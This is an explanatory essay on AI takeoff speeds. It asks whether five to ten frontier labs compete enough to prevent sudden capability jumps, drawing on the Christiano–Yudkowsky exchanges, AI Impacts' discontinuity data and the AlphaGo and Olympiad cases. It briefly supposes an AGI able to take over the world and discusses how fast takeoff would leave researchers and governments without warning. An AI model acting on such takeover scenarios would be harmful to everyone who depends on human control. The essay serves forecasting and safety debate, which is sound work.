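# Whether a handful of frontier AI labs is enough competition to rule out sudden jumps

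## What counts as a jump, and why competition is thought to prevent it

Researchers who forecast artificial intelligence (AI) have disagreed since at least 2008 about how suddenly it will advance. Some expect AI systems to improve in many modest steps until they outdo people at most kinds of work. Others expect one developer's system to leap, at some point, far past everything that came before. This dispute is usually called the debate over takeoff speeds, where "takeoff" means the passage from AI of roughly human ability to AI far above it. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, the economist Robin Hanson predicted in 2008 that the change would be gradual, like the Industrial Revolution, while Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, predicted that it would take between a few hours and a few years. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano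 revived the gradual side with new arguments in *Takeoff speeds* (2018), though Astral Codex Ten reports that even he put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three.

The case for gradual AI progress rests partly on competition. If many developers look for the same improvements, someone finds each one while it is still small, leaving no large improvement for one developer to find alone. That was easy to assume when a university group could still build a leading system. Training one now costs so much that perhaps five to ten organisations can attempt it, and it is not obvious that the argument holds with so few.

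### Frontier labs and frontier training runs

A modern AI model is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on a huge number of adjustable values, called parameters. During training, computers set these values by giving the model examples (mostly text, for a language model), measuring how far its output is from the right one, adjusting every parameter slightly to reduce the error, and repeating this an enormous number of times. Later stages reward the model for completing tasks. Training occupies thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Developers keep paying for more computing power because it has generally produced more capable models.

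A frontier training run uses close to the largest amount of computing power anyone is using to train a model at the time. A frontier lab is an organisation, usually a company, that trains models at or near the best capability available at the time. Both definitions change over time, so a frontier run of 2020 would be a modest one in 2026. The largest runs also don't necessarily produce the best models, since a lab with better methods might reach the best capability with a smaller run, and a badly managed large run might produce a mediocre model.

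Researchers can graph capability over time by scoring different models on the same benchmark, a fixed set of problems with an agreed way of marking the answers. They plot each model's score against its release date and draw a line through the record-holders, the models that scored higher than every earlier one. Computer chess has one of the longer such lines because the Swedish Chess Computer Association has rated programs for decades using Elo, the system that ranks human players.

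Graphs of test scores by release date can mislead. A test stops measuring progress once models answer nearly everything correctly, and a developer can train towards a particular test, so several groups combine many tests into one score. A lab that improves its models every month but releases one only every two years will also seem to outsiders to advance in jumps, even though its staff saw gradual progress.

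### Measuring a jump

A jump is a step in capability that delivers at once what the earlier trend would have taken much longer to deliver. Its size is an amount of time, the months or years of progress at the earlier rate that arrived early. The procedure comes from AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, which a research group wrote for a search through the history of technology, from ship sizes to superconductors. At each new record the researchers estimate the average rate of progress up to the previous record. They divide the new step by that rate, which turns it into years, and subtract the years that really passed:

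$$J = \frac{y_1 - y_0}{r} - (t_1 - t_0)$$

Here $y_0$ and $y_1$ are the old and new records, $t_0$ and $t_1$ their dates, and $r$ the earlier rate.

Suppose the best model scores 100 on some test and the record has been rising by 10 points a year. Six months later, a lab releases a model that scores 125. At the old rate, that 25-point gain would have taken 2.5 years. It took half a year, so the jump is two years. A score of 105 would have been no jump. There would also be no jump if the record had stood still for two and a half years before the 125 arrived, because the formula gives zero when progress stalls and then returns to the old trend.

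It can be hard to decide what the earlier trend was. AI Impacts treats a trend as a straight line or an exponential (growth by a constant percentage) unless the data clearly follow some other curve, and leans towards the exponential in doubtful cases. The choice of curve can greatly change the size of a jump. The *Great Eastern*, an exceptionally large steamship, was about 400 years ahead of the trend if one expects ship size to grow exponentially, but 11 or 13 years ahead if one fits the steeper, hyperbolic curve that Royal Navy ships had been following.

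Astral Codex Ten illustrates the same problem for AI with an invented case, in which a system's IQ triples every year but people can measure it only vaguely. In the year it goes from 5 to 15, somebody publishes a paper in a minor journal. In the year it goes from 66 to 200, society changes beyond recognition. Neither year contains a jump on an exponential trend. But on a straight line that extends the previous year's gain of 44 points (from 22 to 66), the last year's 134 points are worth about three years of progress, a jump of two years. Yudkowsky's complaint about smooth historical curves is roughly that people only afterwards find the measure on which progress was steady, and that it need not be one anyone was watching or cared about.

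AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) found at least one jump of ten or more years' progress in 20 of 38 technological trends, and a jump of a century or more in 15. Many of these jumps came from data too patchy to show a clear trend. The researchers judged only ten events to be jumps of over a century that clearly departed from a well-formed trend. The most famous is the atomic bomb, which was about 7,000 years ahead of trend in energy released per weight of explosive. The researchers chose trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so their figures are a rough upper bound on how often an ordinary trend has one.

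Two of the trends concern AI, and neither contained a ten-year jump. One was the rating of the best chess program from 1984 to 2018, and the other was the error rate in an annual image-recognition contest, where a 2012 program called AlexNet made a celebrated advance. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because the AlexNet comparison had only two years of earlier contest results, and ten years is a very high threshold in a field where the leading models change every few months. A two-year jump in AI would fall well below that threshold but could still be the most important event of the decade. For AI, it makes more sense to report the size of each step than to apply a threshold.

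### Fast progress, and progress in one skill

Speed alone does not make a jump. If the record in the example above climbed by 40 points every year instead of 10, the models would change the world much sooner, but there would still be no jumps. Christiano himself forecasts growth that is very fast by ordinary standards. World output now doubles roughly every 25 years, and he expects it to complete a doubling within four years before it first doubles within one. Those who expect gradual progress think AI's effects will be astonishing before they are overwhelming, and for long enough that people notice.

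A bend is a lasting change in the rate of progress, something between a steady slope and a jump. For example, the highest temperature at which superconductors (materials that carry current without resistance) work had been rising by about 0.4 kelvin a year. In 1987 a new compound put the record 140 years ahead of trend, and after that the rate was 5.7 kelvin a year. AI Impacts keeps measuring against the old rate after one such surprise and switches to the faster rate after two in a row, so it counts a bend as one or two jumps followed by normal progress. Bends probably matter for warning time too, because the first data point after one looks the same as an isolated jump.

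A jump in one skill is also different from a jump in general ability, which is a jump across a broad range of tasks at once. Yudkowsky often cites AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human players of the board game Go. Astral Codex Ten agrees that it was a discontinuous improvement on earlier Go programs. But AlphaGo could only play Go, and on an index that averages fifty tests, a jump in one test moves the average by only a fiftieth as much. Narrow jumps can still matter if the skill is powerful, such as breaking into computer systems or doing AI research. If the competition argument is right, we should also expect narrow jumps, because few people compete at any one narrow task.

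### The competition argument

Stripped down, the argument runs like this:

1. Improvements in AI are valuable, and developers know it.
2. Many actors are looking for them.
3. Each actor takes an improvement as soon as it comes within reach, even a small or half-finished one.
4. So at any moment the improvements that nobody has yet taken are small, and no single actor can take a large step alone.

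Christiano defends the steps at length, mainly by arguing that a slightly worse version of a thing is easier to build and so tends to come first. The effect of competition is called smoothing. Rivals take small gains early, so no large gain is left for one of them to take at once. Suppose a dozen training improvements are within reach, each worth a month of progress at the current rate. If many labs are searching, one finds two, another finds three, and they release models and copy each other, so the record rises gradually. If a single lab is searching and puts all twelve into its next model, that model arrives a year ahead of the trend.

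Smoothing concerns the size of steps, which is easy to confuse with the distance between rivals. A lead is the time by which the best lab is ahead of the next best. For the model that scored 125 when the trend pointed to 105, the lead is two years if the nearest rival is on the trend and keeps to its old pace. If the rival works out the trick and matches the score in three months, the catch-up lag (the time others need to match a capability after it first appears) is three months, but the jump was still two years. A long lead can also build up without any jump, when one lab improves a little faster than the others for many years.

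AI Impacts' data modestly support the argument. The group sorted its trends by how close each measure came to the technology's purpose. Sixteen tracked a product feature that was good to have but not the main purpose, such as the size of a ship, and these contained 73 of the 88 jumps of ten years or more. Six tracked something close to the main purpose, such as the amount of cotton one worker could clean in a day, and these contained two jumps, both shorter than a century. We would expect this pattern if people search hardest for the gains they actually want. But six trends is very few, the sorting was a matter of judgement, and nobody counted the rivals in each field.

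The premise in question is the second. It was never very precise: "many" might mean three or three hundred, and as long as AI research was cheap nobody needed to say which. The price of a frontier training run forces the issue. It is not even clear whom to count, since a group that cannot afford such a run may still discover an improvement, and two labs that share investors or staff may not search separately. (The step from 3 to 4 has a soft spot of its own. It assumes that large gains divide into small ones which are worth having separately, and Yudkowsky replies that there was no slightly worse atomic bomb to serve as a warning of the real one.)

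The atomic bomb is also relevant to how many rivals are enough to prevent a jump. In *Shulman and Yudkowsky on AI progress*, a published exchange, the participant who sides with Christiano on jumps concedes that nuclear weapons are an extreme case, but points out that the power with the most to spend built them. Others could have bet more heavily on the same idea but didn't, partly because the United States could afford many bets at once. On this reading, several governments could in principle have made an enormous gain, but only one did. The same participant adds that the big gains in military power per dollar came only over the following decade, with the hydrogen bomb, and that measured progress in software, such as Elo ratings in games, has been quite continuous.

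### Why it matters, and who thinks what

A jump in general ability would put one developer far ahead and give everyone else no warning. AI Impacts says it studies the subject because advanced AI that arrives in a large jump is more likely to shift power, come sooner than predicted, and be disruptive and dangerous. In Astral Codex Ten's summary, gradual progress lets researchers test systems slightly below human ability and gives governments time to react, although no single actor controls the outcome. If progress is sudden, researchers have to work out safety methods in advance, without such systems to test, and whoever has the first system decides how to use those methods. The slower the takeoff people expect, the more sense it makes to build the capacity to steer governments and companies rather than perfect every technical detail beforehand.

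People disagree about whether a handful of labs can prevent sudden jumps as well as many labs would. Some think a few rich rivals are enough, because each has the money and the motive to pursue any gain it can see. Others think a handful is too few, because with so few independent searches, a large gain can go unnoticed until one lab finds it and pulls ahead. Still others think the number of labs matters little, because the size of the steps depends mostly on whether the technology itself yields large or small discoveries.

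## The case that a few rich rivals are enough

In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano based his argument on how investors behave when a very large prize is in sight. Most of it would apply to three companies as well as to three hundred. In September 2021, Yudkowsky wrote passage-by-passage objections to the essay, and that night the two argued about it for roughly two hours (transcript in Yudkowsky and Christiano 2021).

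### Earlier and cheaper

An AGI (artificial general intelligence) is a system that can do more or less any thinking a person can. Christiano argues that if someone can raise a sum of money, *X*, to train an AGI powerful enough to take over the world, then six months earlier it was almost certainly worth someone's while to raise half of *X* for a system that could "merely radically transform the world". That investor would have made enormous profits for six months before the stronger system existed.

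The same reasoning applies to the investor who raised half of *X*. If the final project costs $100 billion, somebody should have spent $50 billion six months before it, $25 billion a year before it, and about $12 billion 18 months before it. Whoever builds the decisive system has therefore spent only twice as much as a rival that already has a system nearly as good and has been earning money from it.

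Would an investor really take the earlier step? Roughly, the weaker system has to pay for itself before the better one replaces it. If it earns a profit of *p* a month for six months, the condition is

$$6p > \frac{X}{2}$$

For the $100 billion project, that means a bit more than $8 billion a month. A system that could transform the world economy would easily earn that much. If the system were impressive but earned little, nobody would pay for the $50 billion step, and the gap would stay open for whoever could raise the full $100 billion.

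Christiano makes the same argument about military power. If an AGI would give its owner a decisive advantage, somebody else could have spent less to gain a fairly large advantage earlier and used it to take the owner's resources.

This calculation requires only one investor who sees the profit and has the money, however many firms there are. Rivals matter because they make waiting expensive. A developer with no rivals could keep the $50 billion system private and hold out for the $100 billion one. If another developer could also build the $50 billion system, waiting would give that rival six months of profit. On this reasoning, adding a second rich developer matters a great deal and adding a tenth matters very little, though real firms in small markets might behave differently.

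Yudkowsky disputes the assumption that a slightly weaker system earns slightly less money. He says no earlier company had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and a tenth of Amazon's market value, and no cryptocurrency appeared a year before Bitcoin with 95% of the ideas and a tenth of the transactions. Amazon seems to me the weaker example, because part of its value comes from having beaten its competitors, whereas the $50 billion system would have no better competitor for six months. Bitcoin fits the objection better because regulators had already made an earlier digital currency, e-gold, illegal. A version 10% better was therefore worth nothing, while a currency that could get around the regulators was worth a fortune.

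He expects something similar with AI. In his view, new houses, aeroplanes and medicines are held up mostly by the need for permission, so a moderately clever AI would earn little until it was clever enough to get past officials. Christiano replied that factories, solar panels, robots, semiconductors, mining equipment and power lines leave plenty of room for profit, and that it would be odd if every government refused to build things. He also thought AI companies could reach a few hundred billion dollars of revenue a year just by taking over existing spending on technology research.

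The argument requires investors to have foresight as well as a chance to profit, and Yudkowsky doubted that they have it. While he and Christiano were talking, share prices were falling over the troubles of Evergrande, a Chinese property firm that Yudkowsky had been reading about for weeks. Anyone can join the stock market far more easily than the chip or AI industries. If its thousands of traders still react late and suddenly, why should a few AI investors act early and smoothly? Christiano replied that the market had drifted down 2.5% over two weeks before it dropped 1.5% in a few days. Yudkowsky said he had meant the larger price swings close to Evergrande. Neither account of the market settles much about AI, but the exchange shows that foresight is a separate assumption.

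Yudkowsky also worries that the technology may have a threshold, as nuclear reactors do. If each splitting atom in a reactor sets off an average of 0.999 further splits, the reaction dies away, but at 1.001 it keeps growing, so a tiny change in design completely changes the result. An AI that improves itself might behave the same way. Christiano replies that if one system can improve itself from ordinary to overwhelming in a day, some system years earlier could have done it in a month, and would have become overwhelming first.

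A week later, Christiano and Yudkowsky continued the discussion with Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster, and pinned down their disagreement. All three agreed that an AI able to reach vast ability through runaway improvement in two years will exist before one able to do it in two hours. Christiano thinks the slower system will come years earlier, so people will have used it by the time the faster one exists. Yudkowsky thinks the gap might be shorter than the two years the slower system would need. Christiano guessed that the time required roughly halves every year. At that pace, going from two years to two hours would take about thirteen years.

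As evidence of thresholds, Yudkowsky points to chimpanzees and humans, whose brains differ modestly but whose achievements differ enormously. Christiano replies that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so a small change could bring large gains in those abilities. Astral Codex Ten compares this to a company that designs brilliant products for years without a sales department, then opens one and sees sales go from almost nothing to millions overnight. The jump is possible only because nobody had looked for an obvious gain, and AI developers do look for such gains. If this explanation is right, progress is smooth because developers are strongly motivated to find improvements, and a few strongly motivated developers may do as well as many.

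### Innovations and industries

Yudkowsky framed the wider disagreement as whether AGI is more like an innovation or a measure of performance across a whole industry, and Christiano accepted the contrast. In this sense, an innovation comes from a few people with little money, and it can improve in large steps because hardly anyone has tried before. An industry has large budgets and many engineers, and it improves in small steps that outsiders can predict.

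Christiano thinks innovations rarely change the world while they are still new. After the Wright Flyer flew in 1903, aeroplanes had to become much better before they were important, and he thinks this is closely connected to why so few people were working on them at the time. By the time aeroplanes mattered, aviation was an industry. In 2021 he saw deep learning (the training of large neural networks, which underlies modern AI) as an "absolutely stereotypical industry" that was growing fast and becoming more predictable as it grew.

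AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* gives this argument some support, because the group judges that large technological discontinuities are rare in general. But it treats separately the cases where a measure first rises above zero, as happened with powered flight in 1903, and Yudkowsky suspects AGI is one of them.

In a later discussion with Ngo and colleagues, Christiano reduced his view to two beliefs. The first is that doing anything valuable generally takes a lot of work, which he regards as a strong regularity about technology. The second is that more people work on a problem when the returns are bigger, which he regards as a slightly weaker regularity about society. He said that the two "combine disjunctively", meaning that either would be enough to make jumps rare. One developer can take a large step alone only if the step takes little work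 and everyone else has neglected it. The first belief doesn't depend on the number of labs, so part of Christiano's case would survive even if competition were weak.

Yudkowsky agreed that things often take a lot of work but said the conclusion also requires showing that AGI costs something like $100 billion, that several parties will spend $10 billion first, and that $10 billion buys much of the benefit. In his experience, some breakthroughs take 20 people, or 200, and a core research team often works badly beyond about 50. A lab that needed only 50 people and a modest budget wouldn't have to follow other labs through a series of doublings.

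Christiano's best reason for thinking that rich rivals can keep up with each other is probably his 2021 observation that new ideas in AI increasingly did about as much good as a modest increase in model size. He thought even the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, was no huge jump compared with continuing to build bigger models. If he is right, ideas and money are partly interchangeable. When one lab discovers a trick worth a doubling of model size, a rival that doesn't know the trick can match the result by training a model twice as large, as long as it can pay. Secrets therefore give less of an advantage when the other labs are rich, and it hardly matters whether there are four of them or forty. But no rival could afford to match a trick worth a hundredfold increase.

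He estimated that spending in 2021 was about $10 billion a year on AI research and about $100 billion a year on computer hardware research, and he expected trillions by the time AI was transforming the economy. A small team with a clever idea would then be competing with an industry that had already spent trillions. He was picturing Google and its peers, which he thought might grow to 10 or 20% of the American economy, and he did not treat that concentration as a problem for his view.

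For competition to prevent jumps, spending has to be large relative to what there is to win. Christiano uses this condition to explain why some companies have leads. TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer of advanced chips, was ahead of its competitors, but he thought the payoff from overtaking it was tiny compared with the sums at stake in AI. Nvidia, whose chips most AI developers use, could charge what he took to be a tenfold markup because it historically hadn't sold many chips, so nobody gained much by catching up. He is generally surprised when research produces something worth far more than it cost, although a tenfold return on a hand-picked success wouldn't surprise him.

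This explanation could easily become circular, because whenever one firm pulls far ahead, someone can say afterwards that the prize must have been too small to attract proper competition. But Christiano did make a prediction that could fail. He expected competitors to reduce Nvidia's markup as AI made chips more valuable. He had already been betting that way for a year, during which his semiconductor shares rose 50% while Nvidia rose 70%. He admitted that he had been wrong to expect Google to compete harder for the market. One year of share prices is weak evidence, but this market has a big prize and few sellers, which is where his theory ought to hold.

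The atomic bomb is the hardest case for him, and he calls it the outer limit of what he finds plausible. He roughly estimates that the United States accounted for about 35% of the world's munitions spending and that the Manhattan Project took only a couple of percent of munitions spending, so the bomb was a minor project even for the biggest spender. Christiano also relies on how slowly gains per dollar came after the first bomb. Yudkowsky replies that spreading the cost over the whole arms industry can make anything look like business as usual.

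### AlphaGo

Christiano and Yudkowsky keep returning to AlphaGo, the work of Google's DeepMind lab, because they explain its break with the trend differently.

To estimate how far AlphaGo departed from the trend, Christiano pieced the trend together from published graphs, because no rating list for Go programs is as detailed as the one for chess. He first measured progress in handicap stones, the extra stones a weaker player places on the board before a game to even it up. Go programs had improved by about one stone a year from 1980 to 2015. The first published version of AlphaGo was four or five stones stronger than the best program of about four years earlier, and one of those stones came from more powerful hardware, so the improvement was almost exactly on trend.

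The real departure came afterwards, when DeepMind's best later system, which Christiano calls AlphaZero, gained roughly another eight stones. Christiano estimated that this put DeepMind about six years ahead of schedule, then said he would grant "like 5".

Yudkowsky didn't trust the stones. He suspected another measure picked in hindsight, when the obvious unit was Elo. Christiano pointed out that his graph dated from 2014, before AlphaGo. But he also redid the sum in Elo. He took the earlier rate as about 200 points a year, and by DeepMind's figures the new system stood about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012. The formula for the size of a jump then gives

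$$J = \frac{3200}{200} - 5 = 11 \text{ years}$$

because 3,200 points are sixteen years of progress at the old rate and only about five years had passed. He took off at least two years for the hardware the program used while playing, and some more because a program that plays against versions of itself tends to get an inflated rating. That left seven to nine. In a later note he settled on "probably 10 years ahead", which he agreed was a lot more than five.

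Part of the difference comes from how Elo points are converted to stones. DeepMind counted 230 Elo points to a stone, so 3,200 points are about 14 stones. At one stone a year, the jump is nine years instead of eleven. These are one person's quick readings of other people's graphs, and the answer could easily be off by a few years. Still, he had called the jump "a few years" in the conversation a week before, so his estimate grew each time he looked more closely.

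Christiano attributes AlphaGo's jump in playing strength to the arrival of a large lab. The best Go program had tended to be one programmer's project until DeepMind put far more engineering into Go than anyone had before. He expects that a graph of playing strength against research spending would look much less dramatic than one against time. He thinks AI as a whole can't repeat this jump because large labs already produce its best results.

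Yudkowsky reads the same events as a warning. He says AlphaGo contained very little that was new, counting all the standard mathematics, software and chips it relied on, yet computer Go strength jumped sharply above its earlier trend. He doesn't think the wider industry's wealth prevents such jumps. Companies were investing billions in better software at the time, but no other team of about fifteen people with a large company's chips was building a system like AlphaGo. He expects the decisive AI to come from a similarly neglected area, where too few people are investing for their efforts to overlap.

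They agree that Go was a thinly funded problem until one well-funded team took it over. AlphaGo is therefore good evidence that a rich newcomer can make a jump of several years in a neglected field. We can't infer from it what several rich labs would have done, because only DeepMind was seriously trying. If three such labs had been competing on Go from 2010, the best programs might have improved in smaller steps, or one lab might have found the right method first and leapt ahead anyway.

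Chess is the closest thing to a control. Programmers had put far more effort into chess than into Go, and the chess ratings show no ten-year jump, which fits Christiano's account. But those ratings stop in 2018, when chess programs had only just begun to use neural networks, and Christiano said he would want a later data point before judging their effect. He also never produced the graph of Go strength against spending. He called his confidence in it more of a prediction than a result, since he didn't know in detail what had happened in computer Go. His explanation of AlphaGo is plausible but will remain untested until someone makes that graph.

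### Where Christiano expects the argument to fail

Christiano does not claim that competition rules out sudden jumps. When Yudkowsky asked whether hundreds of billions of dollars would be enough or whether it had to be trillions, he said that with hundreds of billions invested it is "hard to pull ahead (though could still happen)".

He also said that his view moves towards Yudkowsky's if the world goes from having spent $100 billion on AI research in its entire history to spending $1 trillion in a single year. For illustration, suppose that each doubling of total historical spending on AI research brings the same gain in capability, and that the total has been doubling once a year. A year that took the total from $100 billion to $1.1 trillion would contain about three and a half doublings, which would put capability about two and a half years ahead of the earlier trend even without new ideas.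 More rivals wouldn't prevent this if they were all raising their budgets at once.

A newcomer that improves faster than the established labs could also cause a jump if it shows its system only after it has gone well past them. Christiano bets that newcomers will usually appear earlier, when their systems are still slightly worse than the best one available, because even then those systems are worth something.

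Christiano thinks a sudden takeoff is very likely if people are unwilling or unable to use AI to speed up AI research, for reasons unrelated to what the AI can do, and then one day become willing. A law, an agreement between companies, or a shared fear of accidents might hold them back. If every lab held back for two years, they would skip four of the doublings described earlier, and the next project could be sixteen times the size of the last one. A single decision might stop five or ten labs, whereas among hundreds of developers in dozens of countries, somebody would probably go ahead anyway. The number of labs therefore matters here, even though it is absent from the original calculation.

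Yudkowsky can imagine Christiano's picture being true, with the path to AGI running straight through the area where everybody is already investing and progress there consisting of many small improvements. But he thinks only particular industries have worked like that, and that Christiano should give a reason for expecting AI to be one of them. When Yudkowsky described that world, he pictured dozens of competitors in it.

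## The case that a handful is too few

Yudkowsky refers to dozens of competitors, but perhaps only five or ten organisations can attempt a frontier training run. People can think a handful is too few because they expect that a few labs will sometimes overlook a large gain, be unable to afford its early stages, or work on it in secret. They needn't share his belief that AI progress will suddenly become uncontrollable.

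### Thousands of traders

Part of Yudkowsky's argument from the stock market is that if a market open to almost anyone can miss a profit, five labs surely can. Evergrande is one of his examples of traders reacting late. He also thought that option prices, which reflect how large a swing traders expect, should have responded to Covid sooner, and that traders should have noticed the trouble in mortgages sooner.

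If thousands of traders react late, fifty labs might too, so the stock market is a weak argument for simply adding labs. Traders read the same news and make similar assumptions, so their mistakes don't cancel out. Extra competitors help only when they look in different places, and the stock market is better evidence for that than for any particular number of labs.

Share prices also move differently from AI capabilities. Yudkowsky allowed that quick, rational traders might make prices move sharply, and said he would then at least expect the move to come earlier. When many alert people trade a share, its price should drop as soon as bad news arrives, because anyone who foresaw a slow decline would sell at once. A sharp fall can therefore indicate strong competition. An AI model can't improve that fast, because somebody has to run the experiments and train it. Budgets can change that fast,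 though. If investors changed their minds about AI within a month, several labs might order much larger training runs at the same time, and Christiano already accepts that a rush of spending could cause a jump.

Yudkowsky gave a closer example of a market with a few rich firms. Intel, and later TSMC, led chipmaking even though competitors were investing billions. Chips kept improving at a fairly regular rate while the leader changed, so an industry of a few firms can have a clear leader without sudden jumps.

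### Empty corners of a crowded field

Christiano expects smooth progress where many people work and jumps where few do. A critic commenting on the published debate objected that this depends on how broadly a field is defined. When the Wright brothers came along, few people were working on heavier-than-air flight, but more were working on flight in general, including balloons and airships. When a startup beats a large company, we can say that many people were working on software or that almost nobody was working on the startup's particular problem. If a small group built a transformative AI from some unexpected "Technology X", a defender of Christiano could say that many people had been working on AI but few on Technology X. The rule isn't much use for forecasting because a field can be redefined afterward to fit any outcome.

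Yudkowsky reads Christiano as predicting that nobody will be able to spend $1 billion on the path that leads to AGI before somebody else has spent $100 million on it. Yudkowsky thinks technologists have often made comparable investments first, because the best direction lay slightly to one side of where everyone was investing. Besides AlphaGo, he cites AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. He says it shocked the field by combining pieces that anyone could have found scattered around AI research but that only DeepMind knew how to combine. Christiano replied that he did not know how many people had been working on the problem and guessed that the program's economic value was small.

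He answered the critic by applying the rule to tasks instead of methods. He would be surprised if an obscure technique rapidly overtook the best existing one at something people care a lot about, even something as broad as making money. This version of the rule can fail, and he accepts that such upsets happen, but he thinks they make up a minority of progress. He also pointed out that the same worry about Technology X would apply to fusion reactors, solar panels, rockets and semiconductors, so if it were sound, the history of those fields should be full of jumps. According to AI Impacts, large jumps are rare in general.

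Christiano's other reply is that a new approach usually starts out worse than the old one. In a small field nobody pays attention to it until it takes the lead, but in a big field people notice it well before then and invest in it a substantial fraction of what they spend on the old approach. He thinks this was true of solar power, digital computers, early cars and deep learning.

Suppose the best existing method scores 100 on some test and gains 10 points a year, while a new method scores 40 and gains 40 points a year. They meet at 120 after two years. Anyone who follows both can see the crossing coming, and the record then bends upwards without a jump. But if nobody outside notices the new method until it reaches 200, four years after the start, the old method will be at 140, and the jump is

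$$J = \frac{200 - 140}{10} = 6 \text{ years}$$

The method is equally good in both cases. The jump depends entirely on whether anyone noticed it early.

The pseudonymous writer Gwern objected that breeders had made horses about a quarter faster since the middle of the nineteenth century, yet an investor who extended that trend and bought shares in buggy-whip makers would have done badly. Christiano replied that there were plenty of bad cars before there were good ones. Another participant answered that the bad cars had attracted little money, which left more room for rapid improvement once people moved their money to cars. That seems a fair point about the size of the jump, but cars still took years to replace horses, and anyone watching cars would have had a long warning.

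Christiano guessed that, for algorithms people care about, about 10% of progress comes from big jumps and the rest from fairly smooth improvement. His critics replied that a few new technologies account for much of the total impact, so jumps could be a small share of progress and still include the advances that matter most. The original critic also distinguished the expected path of progress from the actual one. Someone who can't tell when a breakthrough will come might reasonably forecast a smooth curve by averaging the possible futures, even though none of them is smooth.

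Some of the disagreement disappears when both sides state their odds. Christiano gave a fast takeoff roughly a one-in-three chance, and put 10 to 20% on something as extreme as Yudkowsky imagines. In 2021 he thought AI was unlikely to look fairly different within five years but reasonably likely to within twenty. The critic thought a new technology was unlikely in any particular year but would be unsurprising within a decade, and expected new ideas to change the rate of progress more often than they cause a jump. Another reader doubted even that, citing the chip designer Jim Keller's remark that Moore's law (the steady shrinking of transistors) is a series of separate techniques, each of which works for a while until engineers need another. If so, new ideas mostly keep the old trend going.

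Christiano and Yudkowsky did find one test in a neglected field. In late 2021, when few people were working on automated mathematics, Yudkowsky put at least 16% on an AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by the end of 2025. Christiano first put it below 4%. Yudkowsky worried that if it happened, Christiano could say there had never been much money in the field. In July 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI both announced systems that had scored at gold-medal level. Progress was much faster than Christiano expected, but the result is weaker evidence of a jump, because outsiders could see progress coming in steps. DeepMind's system had finished one point short of gold the year before, and the two labs announced their results within days of each other.

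### When the first useful version costs too much

Christiano grants one situation in which a new technology starts out far better than anything before it. The fixed cost of building it must be a significant share of the economy's output, and there must be no way to pay less upfront and more with each use. He thinks this is rare.

The atomic bomb is the closest historical precedent for a sudden jump. One participant in the wider debate estimated that the enriched uranium in the Hiroshima bomb was worth about a billion dollars, so its designers had a very strong reason not to build a series of poor bombs and learn from them. By contrast, he said, the laser's physical advantage over other light sources was at least as great as the bomb's over ordinary explosives, and the first useful laser was about as simple as the Hiroshima bomb. But the first laser wasn't very useful, which he attributed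 to how cheaply people could try out designs. The comparison suggests that the cost of an attempt matters more than the size of the eventual gain. Christiano, in *Arguments about fast takeoff*, said he would be fairly persuaded of a sudden AI takeoff if the arguments for it were anywhere near as strong as those for nuclear weapons.

Having several rich labs doesn't rule out a sudden jump if even the cheapest useful system is very expensive. Suppose three labs can spend $100 billion, $50 billion and $25 billion, and their budgets double every year. If the cheapest useful system costs $80 billion, only the richest lab can build it, and no useful version will have come before it. With the same budgets, if the cheapest useful system costs $5 billion, the richest lab could have built one more than four years ago, and even the poorest could have built one more than two years ago.

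Frontier training is nowhere near Christiano's condition as he stated it. World output is more than $100 trillion a year, so a $10 billion training run would be at most one ten-thousandth of it. But a lab is limited by its own budget. A company that can spend $40 billion a year would use a quarter of its budget on the same run and could afford very few mistakes. If training costs grow faster than the budgets of the richest labs, frontier training will move closer to the condition when measured against those budgets.

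Still, a useful model can cost less than a frontier run. A lab can train a model with a tenth of the computing power, sell it, and learn from it. It can also spend less on training and let the model use more computing power on each question, which is the kind of exchange that Christiano's condition rules out. Any fixed level of ability also tends to get cheaper over time. Christiano cited an OpenAI study in which the computing power needed to reach a given score in image recognition halved in a bit over a year. None of this was true of the bomb, because a tenth of the necessary uranium produces no explosion.

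A handful of labs could be too few if some important ability appeared only at full size. Christiano himself described a fault that behaves this way. Engineers have to adjust a network's normalisation, the steps that keep the numbers inside it within a workable range, as they add layers. Without those adjustments a large network eventually stops working, and some severe problems show up only at large scale. If faults can stay hidden until a network is large, some benefits might too. A lab would then have to pay for a nearly full-size run to find out whether an idea works, and a field of five labs could afford only a few such tests a year. This is a real possibility, but one fault in network design can't establish that important abilities appear this way.

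### Work that outsiders can't see

The answer to the boundary objection depends on people noticing a new approach while it is still worse than the old one, and a private project can prevent that. In the example above, a lab that kept its new method secret would not have been surprised as the method climbed from 40 to 80, 120, 160 and 200, but everyone else would have seen a jump of six years.

Christiano granted that by 2021 most of the technologies that seemed to burst onto the scene came from big private projects, which perhaps put in twenty person-years of work before announcing anything. He also thought such cases were becoming rarer fairly quickly. He and Yudkowsky disagreed about a recent example, Codex, a model that OpenAI had trained to write computer code. Yudkowsky said it had appeared one day at a surprisingly high level, when the next best coding assistant wasn't useful. Christiano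 agreed that it was a radically better demonstration but said that it wasn't useful yet either. He expected such models to become useful smoothly, with the size of each step depending on "arbitrary decisions about when to release something".

The argument from secrecy depends most directly on the number of labs. Christiano expects surprises to shrink as AI grows, because any one hidden project becomes a smaller part of the whole. That holds if the field grows by adding projects of the same size, but not if a few projects grow with the field. When five labs do most of the work at the frontier, each does perhaps a fifth of it in private, however large the total is. Having many labs would also give outsiders more ways to find out what is possible, since some would publish and more would release models early to attract customers.

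Secrecy can produce a jump only if a lab progresses faster than the public trend while its work is hidden. If every lab holds its models back for six months, the public record runs six months behind but rises at the same rate. A lab that works in secret for six months at twice the usual pace surprises outsiders by six months of progress. To surprise them by two years of progress, it would have to keep up that pace in secret for two years, or go five times as fast for six months. Going five times as fast is less far-fetched than it sounds if a lab's own models speed up its research, but the lab would also have to keep that progress secret.

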